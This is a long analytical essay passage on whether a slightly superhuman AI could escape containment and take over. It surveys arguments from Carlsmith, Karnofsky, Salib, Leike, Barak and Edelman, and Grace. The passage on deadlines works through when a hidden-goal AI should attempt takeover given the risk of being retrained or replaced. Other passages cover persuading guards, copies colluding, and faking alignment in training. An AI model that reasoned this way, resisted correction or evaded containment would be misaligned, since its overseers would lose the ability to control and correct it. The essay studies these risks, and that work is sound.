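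The theorem applies equally to software that is not intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and have good reason to feel safe. They accept that useful approximate methods may exist, with an error rate that is very small but never zero, and that computability theory can't determine whether the practical safety of phones will extend to superintelligence. The safety of phones is only mildly reassuring about AI, because phones don't plan against their owners. But because the theorem covers both phone apps and vastly superhuman minds, it can't help us estimate a minimally superhuman AI's chances of taking over.

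### Leaving the AI without a good option

Carlsmith's "option control" applies more directly to the thought experiment. Ideally, it would leave an AI no option with a real chance of leading to takeover, so whether the AI took over would no longer depend on whether it wanted to.

Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) says that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. The environment includes both the AI's immediate surroundings, such as the security of the company that runs it, and the wider world, such as how well countries would work together against an escaped AI. Containment covers the immediate surroundings, so it is only one part of controlling an AI's options.

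Many writers on AI safety have thought containment hopeless for a superintelligence. The main reason is that a superintelligence could use what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies. People might be unable to think of these plans beforehand, and so couldn't block them. They might also fail to recognise the plans under way, and so couldn't interrupt them. Bostrom writes of a boxed superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out." Carlsmith adds that oversight costs money and takes time, that an AI may work against it, and that people still understand little of what happens inside these systems.

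Carlsmith thinks defenders would need to do work of superhuman quality to reliably close off a superintelligence's options. They might manage this by combining many weaker AIs that they had reason to trust. If they had to use AIs they couldn't trust, those AIs might collude with the one they were guarding, and Carlsmith considers relying on them "extremely dicey".

He is more hopeful about AIs at roughly human level. Their strategies would be more limited, and if people could recognise every one of them while it was under way, the problem of superhuman strategies, as he defines it, would go away. He calls focusing on such systems, which might fall within his "sweet spot", one of humanity's most promising paths. The other difficulties would remain, and an AI at roughly human level overall might still far surpass people in some subjects and form plans there that they couldn't recognise.

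A minimally superhuman AI is slightly above the level that gives Carlsmith most hope. It could probably devise some plans that the best human groups would not have thought of. But recognising a plan is usually easier than inventing it. Many chess players can understand a grandmaster's move once it is on the board, even if they would never have found it themselves. An AI only slightly ahead of people might therefore often surprise its guards but still have trouble hiding what it was doing. Containment seems likely to reduce its chances much more than those of a vastly superior AI, although nobody has measured the difference.

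Even incomplete option control can help, because it affects both whether the AI tries to take over and whether it succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and its best harmless alternative at 40. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the AI is certain to try, as the thought experiment assumes, containment that cuts that chance from 60% to 30% halves the chance of a takeover. If the AI is free to choose and judges its chances correctly, the same containment stops it from trying.

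Making the harmless alternative more attractive would have the same effect. If it were worth 65 to the AI instead of 40, even a 60% chance of takeover would not be tempting. Carlsmith treats such rewards for cooperation as a second kind of option control. He says people would have to find out what the AI wants, offer enough of it, and convince the AI that they will keep their promise. They would also have to ensure that the reward benefited the AI more if it cooperated than if it rebelled. He is more optimistic about AIs whose wishes are short-term or easily satisfied than about those that always want more resources in the long run.

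Rewards would have little influence on an AI that could easily take whatever it wanted, but a minimally superhuman AI would have more reason to accept a deal. Carlsmith thinks that people will probably need a mature science of controlling AI motives by the time they build full superintelligence, and that option control, which means shaping the options available to an AI, is most promising before then.

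### Talking one's way out

The two role-plays that Yudkowsky won in 2002, playing the AI, suggest that a human guard is a weak point in any containment, but the stakes were small. Yudkowsky had agreed to pay the first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, $10 if he kept the AI in its box, and the second, David McFadzean, $20. The only rules agreed beforehand were secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Both gatekeepers had doubted that anyone could persuade them to let the AI out.

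Those two games are the best known, but Yudkowsky later played three more against people who stood to lose thousands of dollars if they released him. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing, with three wins in five games overall.

The results are hard to explain away completely, because a gatekeeper could win by refusing for two hours. If a human like Yudkowsky can sometimes talk his way out over text, a more persuasive AI should presumably succeed more often.

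But five games are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three wins out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large stakes, which may suggest that gatekeepers resist better when they have more to lose. This is also weak evidence, because if the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, he would still have won both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

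Secrecy is a more serious limitation, since outsiders can't judge whether the arguments would have worked on anyone else or only worked because it was a game. The same person played the AI each time, and the gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the question, not a random sample of people or of security staff. A real guard would have much stronger reasons to refuse, because releasing a hostile AI could be a disaster, but might also have stronger reasons to agree if the AI appeared friendly and offered something as valuable as a cure for a sick child.

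The game also uses a form of containment that few companies use. A sealed AI talks to one person, who can release it by saying so. In an ordinary deployment, the AI already talks to many people and has access to some systems, but no customer has the authority to release it. Persuasion could still help the AI, but winning over one person would gain it less than it gained Yudkowsky.

### Prisoners and guards

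GoteNoSente, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests looking at prisons, which offer far more data. According to GoteNoSente, prisoners and prison staff play essentially the AI-box game a million times a day, and the prisoners nearly always lose. Prisoners have plenty of time to think, strongly want to get out, and can talk to their guards every day, yet real escapes appear to be extremely rare.

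Prisons are useful evidence against the idea that a clever talker will soon persuade any guard. Prison guards work in teams, under rules, and face real penalties for letting someone go. These conditions are closer to those in a well-run company than to those in a two-hour game between volunteers. However, a minimally superhuman AI would be slightly more capable than the best human groups, while most prisoners are not more capable than the whole prison staff. Prisons have also had centuries to learn from their failures.

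Prisoners of war may be a closer comparison, because some camps held organised groups of skilled officers who devoted themselves to escaping. In the Great Escape of March 1944, 76 Allied airmen got out of the German camp Stalag Luft III, and the Germans recaptured 73 of them. A capable group defeated its containment, but most of its members were free only briefly, in a country their enemies controlled.

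GoteNoSente's count of escapes leaves out prisoners who fail to return from permitted time outside. That is a fair way to judge prison walls, but a commercially deployed AI is more like a prisoner on day release than one in a locked cell, because its owner sends it out to work for customers. Prisons can also be strict because they don't depend on what prisoners produce. Even secure confinement doesn't always end a prisoner's influence, since some gang leaders have kept directing crimes from their cells.

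In another comment, GoteNoSente argues that much of the debate about superintelligence assumes "overpowered adversaries". The US National Security Agency has long been good at hacking, but probably couldn't take over the world even with the full support of the American military, so a slight lead in computer security would not be enough for an AI to take over the internet. GoteNoSente also thinks imagining an all-powerful opponent makes security worse by distracting people from real dangers they could find and fix.

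The comparison with the NSA is fair on hacking skill, but as a general argument it has the same weakness as the comparison with Microsoft. People inside the agency would resist or report colleagues who tried to take over the world, while an AI's copies might all have the same goal.

### What a careful developer does

OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published that November, combines four safeguards: alignment, limits on what a model can reach, systems that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once its staff, and later the public, begin to use a model, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on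 alignment, according to the same report.

This is the trade-off between safety and usefulness in practice, since isolation is tightest before the model has any customers. It also affects what "reasonable containment" can mean in the thought experiment. Because the experiment assumes that alignment has failed, only three of the four safeguards would be working as intended, and alignment is the one that becomes more important as more people use the model.

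A company's precautions could reduce a minimally superhuman AI's chances of taking over a great deal during research, but much less after release. During research, the AI would have to get past strong isolation before it could affect much outside the company. After release, it would already have some access to the outside world, so its chances would depend more on how much it could do toward a takeover through its ordinary work without anyone noticing, and on how long it had.

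## What if it has little time or cannot improve itself?

People could further limit a released AI by running it only for a short time or by preventing it from becoming more capable. These restrictions are related, because an AI with a year to spare might use it to improve itself, but they have different effects. A deadline rules out slow plans, even for an AI clever enough to carry them out. Preventing self-improvement still allows slow plans, but it keeps the AI from becoming the vastly superior mind of the classic argument.

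### How much thinking fits into a month

A deadline fixes the calendar time. How much thinking the AI can do before then depends on its speed and the number of its copies. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI run day and night for 30 days, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. Together they do

10,000 × 10 × 30 = 3,000,000 person-days,

or about 8,200 person-years of thinking. Yet no single line of thought is longer than 10 × 30 = 300 human days, because the copies work side by side. Events outside the computer still take as long as they take.

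| Deadline | Total thinking by all copies | Longest single line of thought | Time for outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 270 person-years | 10 human days | 1 day |
| 30 days | 8,200 person-years | 300 human days | 30 days |
| One year | 100,000 person-years | 10 human years | 1 year |

Adding copies increases only the total amount of thinking, while making each copy faster also lengthens the longest line of thought. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. In 30 days they would do 500 times as much thinking as the 10,000 copies in the example, but their longest line of thought would be only five times as long, at about four human years.

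This matters because some work has to happen in order. A project that would take one person 100 years might consist of 99% work that can be divided freely among workers and 1%, a year's work, that consists of steps that each depend on the one before. At ten times human speed, the 10,000 copies could finish the divisible part in about nine hours, but the remaining year of work would take them 36.5 days. They would miss a 30-day deadline even though they could do about eighty times as much thinking in that time as the project needs. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

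Waiting for people or machines also limits how fast an AI can act. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AIs that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of the software they use may slow them down. A plan that needs 100 human days of thought and 20 days of waiting would take 30 days at 10 times human speed and 21 days at 100 times.

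AI in Context quotes a similar calculation from Yudkowsky and Soares's story about the AI Sable. Sable runs on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. It thinks in "vectors", lists of numbers that it uses in place of words, and produces a hundred of them a second on each processor. If a vector is worth one word, a person would need 14,000 years to do as much thinking. But by the same figures, each processor does only about 30 human days of thinking.

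Whether Sable has had 14,000 years or one month therefore depends on how well the processors combine their work. The book assumes they combine it very well and compares them to 200,000 brains that share memories. AI in Context's retelling uses separate copies instead, which is closer to how current models run. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, doubted that separate copies would add up to a single superintelligence. If a million copies each learn a different task, nobody can simply merge them into one model of the same size that does all million tasks equally well.

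### How a deadline changes the AI's choices

The thought experiment assumes that the AI tries to take over, so a deadline there only limits what the AI can finish. A real AI would also decide whether and when to try. *Loss of control*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists "strategic patience" among the advantages of hostile AIs, which might behave well until their position was overwhelming. An AI that will run for only a month can't do this. If its best plan takes a year, it has no reason to start unless escaped copies or people working for it could carry on after the deadline.

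An AI may also face unannounced deadlines. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the EA Forum, considers an AI that is hiding its real goals during training. Further training might change those goals, even by accident, which the essay calls "goal decay". The developers might also find better safety methods or abandon the model for a newer, better one. The essay suggests that such an AI would weigh these risks against how quickly its chances of success were improving.

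As an invented example, suppose an attempt today would succeed 10% of the time and each month of waiting adds five percentage points. Each month also brings a 15% risk that the developers will retrain or replace the AI. Its best choice is to wait four months. It then has a 52% chance of still being in place and, if it is, a 30% chance of success, for an overall chance of about 16%. But if the monthly risk is 40%, any wait lowers its overall chance, so it does best to try at once.

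So a short deadline could make the AI attempt a takeover earlier than it otherwise would, with a lower chance of success. It could also deter the AI from trying, if the AI values cooperation more than a 10% chance of ruling the world. Although the defenders would still run a 10% risk of losing everything, an early, weak attempt is usually better for them than a late, strong one, and they would learn something if they survived it.

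If waiting is dangerous for an AI, the first serious takeover attempt might come from what the essay calls a "minimum viable takeover AI". The essay suggests that such an AI could be meaningfully below human level at many tasks while being superhuman at others. It might still have many of the odd weaknesses of current models, so defences that would be useless against a true superintelligence could work against it.

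Readers disagreed about how calculating such a system would be. One expected some AIs to break out too early and others to wait too long, because nobody had selected them for good judgement about their own future goals. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would act quite rationally overall. A third objected to the choice between attacking and waiting, arguing that an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably look first for other ways to get what it wanted, as people do.

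### What a ban on self-improvement would cover

An AI could become more capable by changing its own weights, building a successor, learning during use, or gaining computing power, which lets it run faster or run more copies but adds no new skill. Banning one of these leaves the others open, so an AI forbidden to change its weights could still build a far more capable successor.

Developers can enforce some of these bans more easily than others. They control the machines that train models, and they can compare an AI's weights with a stored copy to check for changes. They also decide how much computing power it gets, at least until it escapes. Learning during use is harder to forbid, because customers want an assistant that remembers their projects.

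A ban on self-training would not cover the training that the developer carries out, which the AI could still influence. AI in Context explains that this is what happens in the book, where Sable never retrains itself but influences training its developer was already going to do. AI in Context simplified this for its video by having Sable retrain itself, so the ban would have forbidden only what Sable does in the video.

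Public proposals mostly concern later generations of AI. According to the technology magazine Stuff, Anthropic's leaders called in 2026 for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Such a pause might hold back the next generation but still let an existing AI run more copies and learn on the job.

### Winning by numbers

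Many people who fear AI takeover do not think it requires self-improvement. The best-known version of this view is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky supposes that AIs can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more, and argues that the danger comes from how many of them there could be.

Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has just trained it has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated that if the first human-level system arrived around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He based this on a published forecast of computing costs. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run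 more copies on each computer, until there were billions of them.

Karnofsky compares this to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would be alarmed, even if none of them were geniuses.

The argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but it still requires some kinds of growth. The AIs could gain computing power by renting more computers or running them more efficiently, so a thorough ban on growth would cover both. They would then have only the copies they started with, and containment would limit their number. Karnofsky says there would be more copies if the AIs arrived later, so there would be fewer if they arrived earlier, as many forecasters now expect.

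Estimates for existing systems are smaller but still large. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that GPT-5 produced each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and by that measure it would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

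That figure measures human workloads, and only for tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI was running 7 million copies. On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They give little weight to such counts, because they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person. But they also argue, in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, that once computers can do something at all, they can soon do it on an enormous scale, as happened with calculators. A million copies would therefore be running soon after the arrival of the first AI that could take over with that many.

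By Epoch AI's estimate, the 10,000 fast copies in the earlier example would need little of a large company's computing power. Running day and night, they do as much work as 300,000 people working eight-hour days, or about 4% of the 7 million in that estimate. However, a minimally superhuman AI may cost much more to run than GPT-5 did. Many models now do better when they spend longer on each problem, so the first system might surpass the best human groups only by using a lot of computing power on every task. There could then be few copies at first, though running costs would probably fall.

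Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would do an immense amount of thinking in a year, but if they thought at human speed, no line of thought would last longer than one human year. They would also need access to the computers. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, another forum post, guesses that roughly human-level models could kill everyone before anything much more intelligent existed, provided they took over their servers and could run many fast copies. Containment is meant to prevent that. So the argument from numbers shows that banning self-improvement would not by itself make an AI safe, but it gives little reason to think that a well-contained AI would take over.

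### The AI's own alignment problem

An AI might also decline to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. If the new system has different goals, its maker may have created a stronger rival.

Salib considers several ways an AI might avoid this. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a better one and gives it the same goal. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes, they will compete for steel, and the better one will win. The first AI could instead train the new one on a reward they share. But training often produces goals that only resemble what the trainers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, which were always scarce during training. When there were later twice as many keys as chests,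 the AI kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Similarly, a paperclip maker might come to value bending metal for its own sake, and its successor might learn to value casting it, so each would regard the other's work as a waste of metal.

The AI can't easily solve this by copying its real goals into the successor. In current systems those goals are spread across billions of numbers in a form nobody knows how to read, and Salib expects the AI to have as much difficulty reading them as its makers do.

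Exact copies avoid the problem of training. But if an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, its copies are competitors, and Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely. Large groups also tend to behave in ways their members didn't intend. Faster hardware seems less risky to Salib, though the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI hesitates depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning what it builds. An AI that recognises the danger before it can align a successor pauses until it has solved alignment, while one that can align a successor first never has a reason to stop. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off near human ability for a time, at least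 if the decision is left to the AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on their book's website). Such AIs might learn to understand and edit their own weights, or design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. An AI with a very simple goal would also have less to pass on to a successor than people do.

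Salib's argument is more convincing about what a cautious AI would prefer than about what will happen. In a debate that KvmanThinking (2025) started with the question *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, one participant imagined a hundred AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor that might not share their goals and the hundredth builds it. KvmanThinking replied that any AI with goals would care whether its successor shared them. The first participant answered that existing AI agents, when asked to make code run faster, usually do so without worrying that the code might help to train a rival. Another participant observed that developers will use AI to improve AI in any case, and have already begun.

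Salib answers part of this by arguing that AIs could cooperate to resist an arms race more easily than people can. That may be true, but if AIs jointly obstructed their developers' research, it would suggest that people were not in control.

If Salib is right about what cautious AIs want, the danger may come sooner. KvmanThinking suggested that an AI might be able to take over before it could safely make itself more intelligent. An AI that can't align its own successor also has to expect its developer to replace it soon with a system that has other goals. That replacement is one of the unannounced deadlines that make an early attempt attractive. A minimally superhuman AI in this position would have to rely on the abilities it already had.

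### Falling behind, or racing ahead

An escaped AI that could not improve itself would probably lose influence as its abilities fell behind those of newer systems. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, made this argument in a 2023 essay that *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes at length. He thinks an escaped model would most likely be unable to compete with the leading companies at making better models, because that takes a great many processors and world-class research skill. He still takes escape seriously, because it is probably impossible to find and secure every copy of a model that has got out.

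Leike adds that if the escaped model could improve itself, its original owner could already use the same model to do this with more computers, provided the owner's alignment methods were good enough. The escaped model would also face the alignment problems that Salib describes. It might pursue a less ambitious goal, such as earning enough through crime to pay for its computers. Leike expects this to cause a lot of harm, but not necessarily a catastrophe.

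A commenter on the 2026 forum post *But have the weights left the server?* similarly concluded that AIs loose on the internet would do damage but would not take over, because they could not improve faster than the AIs inside the laboratories. The commenter added that rogue AIs might still lead to a takeover indirectly, because their presence could make it impossible to pause development, and a later system might then succeed.

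This is a good reason to expect a fixed AI's chances to decline over the years, but it matters little over 30 days, when few better models are likely to appear. It also assumes that the newer models would help the people looking for the escaped one. If they shared its goals instead, being outdated would be much less of a disadvantage. Leike also acknowledges that although better security prevents more escapes, the models that do get out will be the more capable ones.

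How much an AI would lose by being unable to improve itself depends on how far and how fast it could have improved. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think that people are near them. Some critics had argued that more intelligence soon stops helping, because errors build up as anyone predicts further ahead, as in weather forecasting, and more computing power can't remove them. But in a large forecasting contest on world events, the best amateurs predicted 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted 100 days ahead, without special knowledge of most of the subjects.

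Sotala's review of research on expertise is less encouraging for an AI with little time. People become experts where the world is fairly regular and they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters do well. Intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and people who select staff do badly, because each case is different and they may never learn whether their judgement was correct.

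Much of a takeover would resemble the analyst's work. An AI can test a thousand programs in an afternoon, but in 30 days it might see only a few governments react to a crisis. If it thought ten times as fast, it would have ten times as long to reflect on those few cases, but it wouldn't see any more of them. Learning during use would therefore help it most with software and mathematics, and least with politics. It could still make better use of old evidence than people do, as the best forecasters did with the news.

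Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction don't meaningfully restrict what AI could do, and that nobody had found a substantial minimum for how long it would need. In Sotala's view, AI systems could plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. This means that we can't rule out such rapid growth, which isn't evidence that it is likely. The extraordinary progress in mathematics between 2023 and 2026 took three years and vast amounts of new computing power.

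### What each restriction takes away

A deadline weakens the disjunctive argument mainly by leaving the AI fewer routes. It rules out those that need long preparation, such as waiting for society to hand over more of its work, and leaves less time to recover from a failure and try again. It does less to prevent several attempts at once, because the AI can still do a very large amount of thinking in total.

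A ban on self-improvement mainly reduces the AI's chance of taking over by each route. Its ability, and its judgement about plans it has never been able to practise, stay just above those of the best human groups. Nor can one still argue that any weakness would be temporary. However, unless the ban also covers computing power, it does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument from numbers.

The combined effect of a deadline and a ban on self-improvement depends on how much the routes they rule out overlap. In the earlier example, the AI had ten independent routes with a 20% chance each, which together gave it an 89% chance of success. When the deadline and the ban each rule out five routes, the AI still has a 67% chance if they are the same five, but none if the two sets don't overlap. In practice, the overlap is probably large, because becoming more capable usually takes time, so most routes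 that depend on it are also slow.

Allowing self-improvement would therefore change little in the supervised day described earlier, because training a leading model takes weeks or months. Only gains that need no long training, such as better software or more computing power, could arrive in time. A ban on self-improvement matters much more in the commercial year. Without it, the AI could help train a successor by the spring, and people might spend the rest of the year facing an AI well beyond minimally superhuman.

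## Would people and other AIs be able to stop it?

An AI that gets past its containment would still have to overcome people and other AIs to take over. Its developer would be looking for it, and other companies, governments and their AI systems might be too. Whether a minimally superhuman AI could beat them depends on how much a small lead in intelligence helps in the real world, and on whether its opponents act together.

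### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps surprisingly little with long-term strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at software, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that an AI could plan over years. But a plan that depends on many people reacting to one another soon becomes unpredictable, much like the weather. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple one, but neither does better than the seasonal average for a day several months away.

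Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. If an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human can judge the reasoning. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that takes years to work and has no short explanation, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen because it has checked the possible replies. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a board would follow one blindly.

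Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish army's cognitive tests, on which heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors about 0.6, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. These scores are weak evidence because, as one reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, selecting leaders for any other quality they need will lower their average score, even if more intelligence always helps.

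Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, thought the argument from chaos was mistaken. Weather stays within a limited range of conditions, so small measurement errors eventually make the starting point useless for prediction. Wealth and technology have no such limit on any relevant scale, and both have kept growing. Barak replied that such trends are the predictable part of the future and that simple rules capture them best. He may be right that a superhuman forecaster would know little more about economic growth than an ordinary investor does, but an AI could still be better at acquiring a share of that growth.

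The argument is most convincing for plans that run for decades. The forecasting contest Sotala described showed that skill still matters over a single year. One reader said that an AI with no advantage in long plans would make short ones. Another argued that an AI doesn't have to be better at long-range planning in general if it can find one long-range plan that works.

### People with AI tools

The contest that matters to Barak and Edelman is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools of their own. They call an AI "short-term" if it does jobs that someone can evaluate when they are finished, such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification. They think losing control to AI would require two things:

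1. Powerful AIs with long-term goals will exist.
2. In several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

If the second is false, people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems without ambitions, and can use those systems to secure software and monitor other AIs.

Barak and Edelman doubt the second claim partly because long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds about 35% of the time, but a fifty-step plan succeeds only about 0.5% of the time, so an AI in training would rarely see a long plan succeed. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in politics. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, though it took humanity thousands of years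 to discover.

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true. Developers have since used it to produce systems that excel at mathematics and programming. But a proof is the kind of work that Barak and Edelman call short-term, so AI's success in mathematics still fits their prediction that AI would do best at work people can check.

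Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also expects better tools to narrow the gap. In 2015, an AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than a human artist, but in late 2022 it might have been hardly faster than an artist using an image generator. Grace allows that an independent AI would keep some advantages, because it can consider the final goal at every step and use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. For example, people who multiply well in their heads do it more often than people who have to find a calculator. This smoothness matters in a fast exchange but hardly at all in one large decision, when people have plenty of time to use their tools. Similarly, the chess engines that played without a rook did much worse when their opponents had longer to think.

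An emergency would therefore be a bad time to rely on human judgement assisted by AI. If the AI's advice arrived faster than anyone could check it, officials would have to follow it or ignore it. One reader asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" might become an "AI with a human peripheral". If officials followed advice they couldn't check, people would remain in charge only as long as the AI advisers were trustworthy.

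### What else makes people powerful

Grace questions the assumption that humans dominate other species because each human is intelligent. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge that earlier people accumulated and from cooperation with millions of others. The Manhattan Project still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI slightly better than the best individual to outdo a whole society.

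The conclusion is less reassuring if the AI is slightly better than the best human groups, since it could then do the work of a large project. Adding people also does little to solve some problems. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first AI to solve one is only a little better than the best person, yet it has surpassed all of humanity at that task.

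Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. Grace thinks AIs might not own property and their earnings might go to their owners. Employers may prefer a person with good tools to a slightly better AI whose goals they can't verify. An escaped AI would be even worse off, because it would have to hide what it was or find people willing to work for it anyway.

Among people, intelligence brings only a moderate advantage. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace rejects the usual objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much, because the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is large in many activities. In chess, it may be comparable to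 the gap between random moves and amateur play.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little intelligence helps. A reader replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a dog to give up a bone, because they can distract it or offer it something it wants more. A minimally superhuman AI would not have as large a lead over people as people have over dogs, but the example suggests that the more intelligent side can succeed without winning an argument.

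Grace's broadest objection is that the usual case for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations. A large company seeks power, pursues goals that differ from what is best for humanity, and can do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning, corporations should be on course to take control of the future and ruin it, but few people believe this. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who restrain them, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace replies that the case for AI catastrophe should then include these differences explicitly. It would also have to show that the differences are large enough to change the outcome.

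### Copies, speed and divided opponents

Coordination is probably the most important difference, because copies of one AI might all have the same goal, unlike the staff of Microsoft or the NSA. Despite her doubts, Grace thinks AIs would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge.

A shared goal would not solve every coordination problem, though. Plotters in a military coup have to find out who will join them before the government discovers the plot, and even soldiers who want the government to fall may stay in their barracks if they expect others to do the same. Copies of an AI could predict one another's choices better than soldiers can, but copies working for different customers would still need to know when to act. If investigators caught one copy plotting, they would have reason to suspect all the others.

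Speed is another advantage for the AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak warned that human institutions adapt much more slowly than AI develops. Experts knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of checking whether data has changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Commercial aviation took fifty years to cut its fatality rate about a hundredfold, even though everyone involved wanted safer flights. People might therefore work out how to stop an AI long before most organisations acted.

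Barak thinks detection is more important than prevention because an attacker who keeps trying needs to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection every time. Barak's point was about people misusing AI, but it also applies to an AI whose plan has many steps. Detection helps only if someone responds in time.

The opponents may also be divided. A company might hide an escape from its competitors, and a government might mistake an AI's actions for an attack by another country. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men, just after a civil war had split the empire, and many local people later fought on the Spanish side. The Spaniards also had steel weapons and horses, and European diseases had probably spread ahead of them, so the example is weak evidence of what a small lead in intelligence could do by itself. It does show that counting everyone on the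 other side can greatly overstate the opposition. But a common threat can also unite rivals, as it did the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His first example is Kim Jong Un, whose goals are far from most people's and who is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs. Other countries have contained him so far because they are much stronger. But Kim has a country to lose and can't copy himself, so he may be easier to deter than an escaped AI.

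### Whose side other AIs would take

Whether people could stop an escaped AI would depend heavily on what other AIs did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the escaped AI has 0.1% of all the computing power used to run AI. If every other system defends people, the defenders have 999 times as much computing power as the escaped AI. If copies of the same model account for another 20% and all join it, the defenders' advantage falls to about four to one. If most of the remaining systems then do nothing, the escaped AI and its copies may have the advantage.

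Barak wants developers to devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and protection. The defence could then grow along with AI, and each new rogue system would face many others of similar ability. The plan works only if most of those systems are loyal, or at least have aims so narrow that they don't depend on who wins.

Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short tasks should not consistently acquire a long-term goal unless that goal is somehow connected with success at those tasks. In the discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a critic described one such connection, in which an AI with almost any long-term goal might perform well in training so that its developers would not change the goal. Its good behaviour would then look the same as a loyal system's, and training would reward both. Another participant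 found this speculative but plausible, and doubted that anyone could yet predict which kind of system training would favour.

Defenders could not assume that their AIs would fail independently. Systems from different companies might acquire similar hidden goals because their developers used similar methods. If their hidden goals differed, the AIs would be rivals, and one might expose another to prevent it from winning. But they might instead make a deal to share power, and people could then lose control without any single AI defeating all the others.

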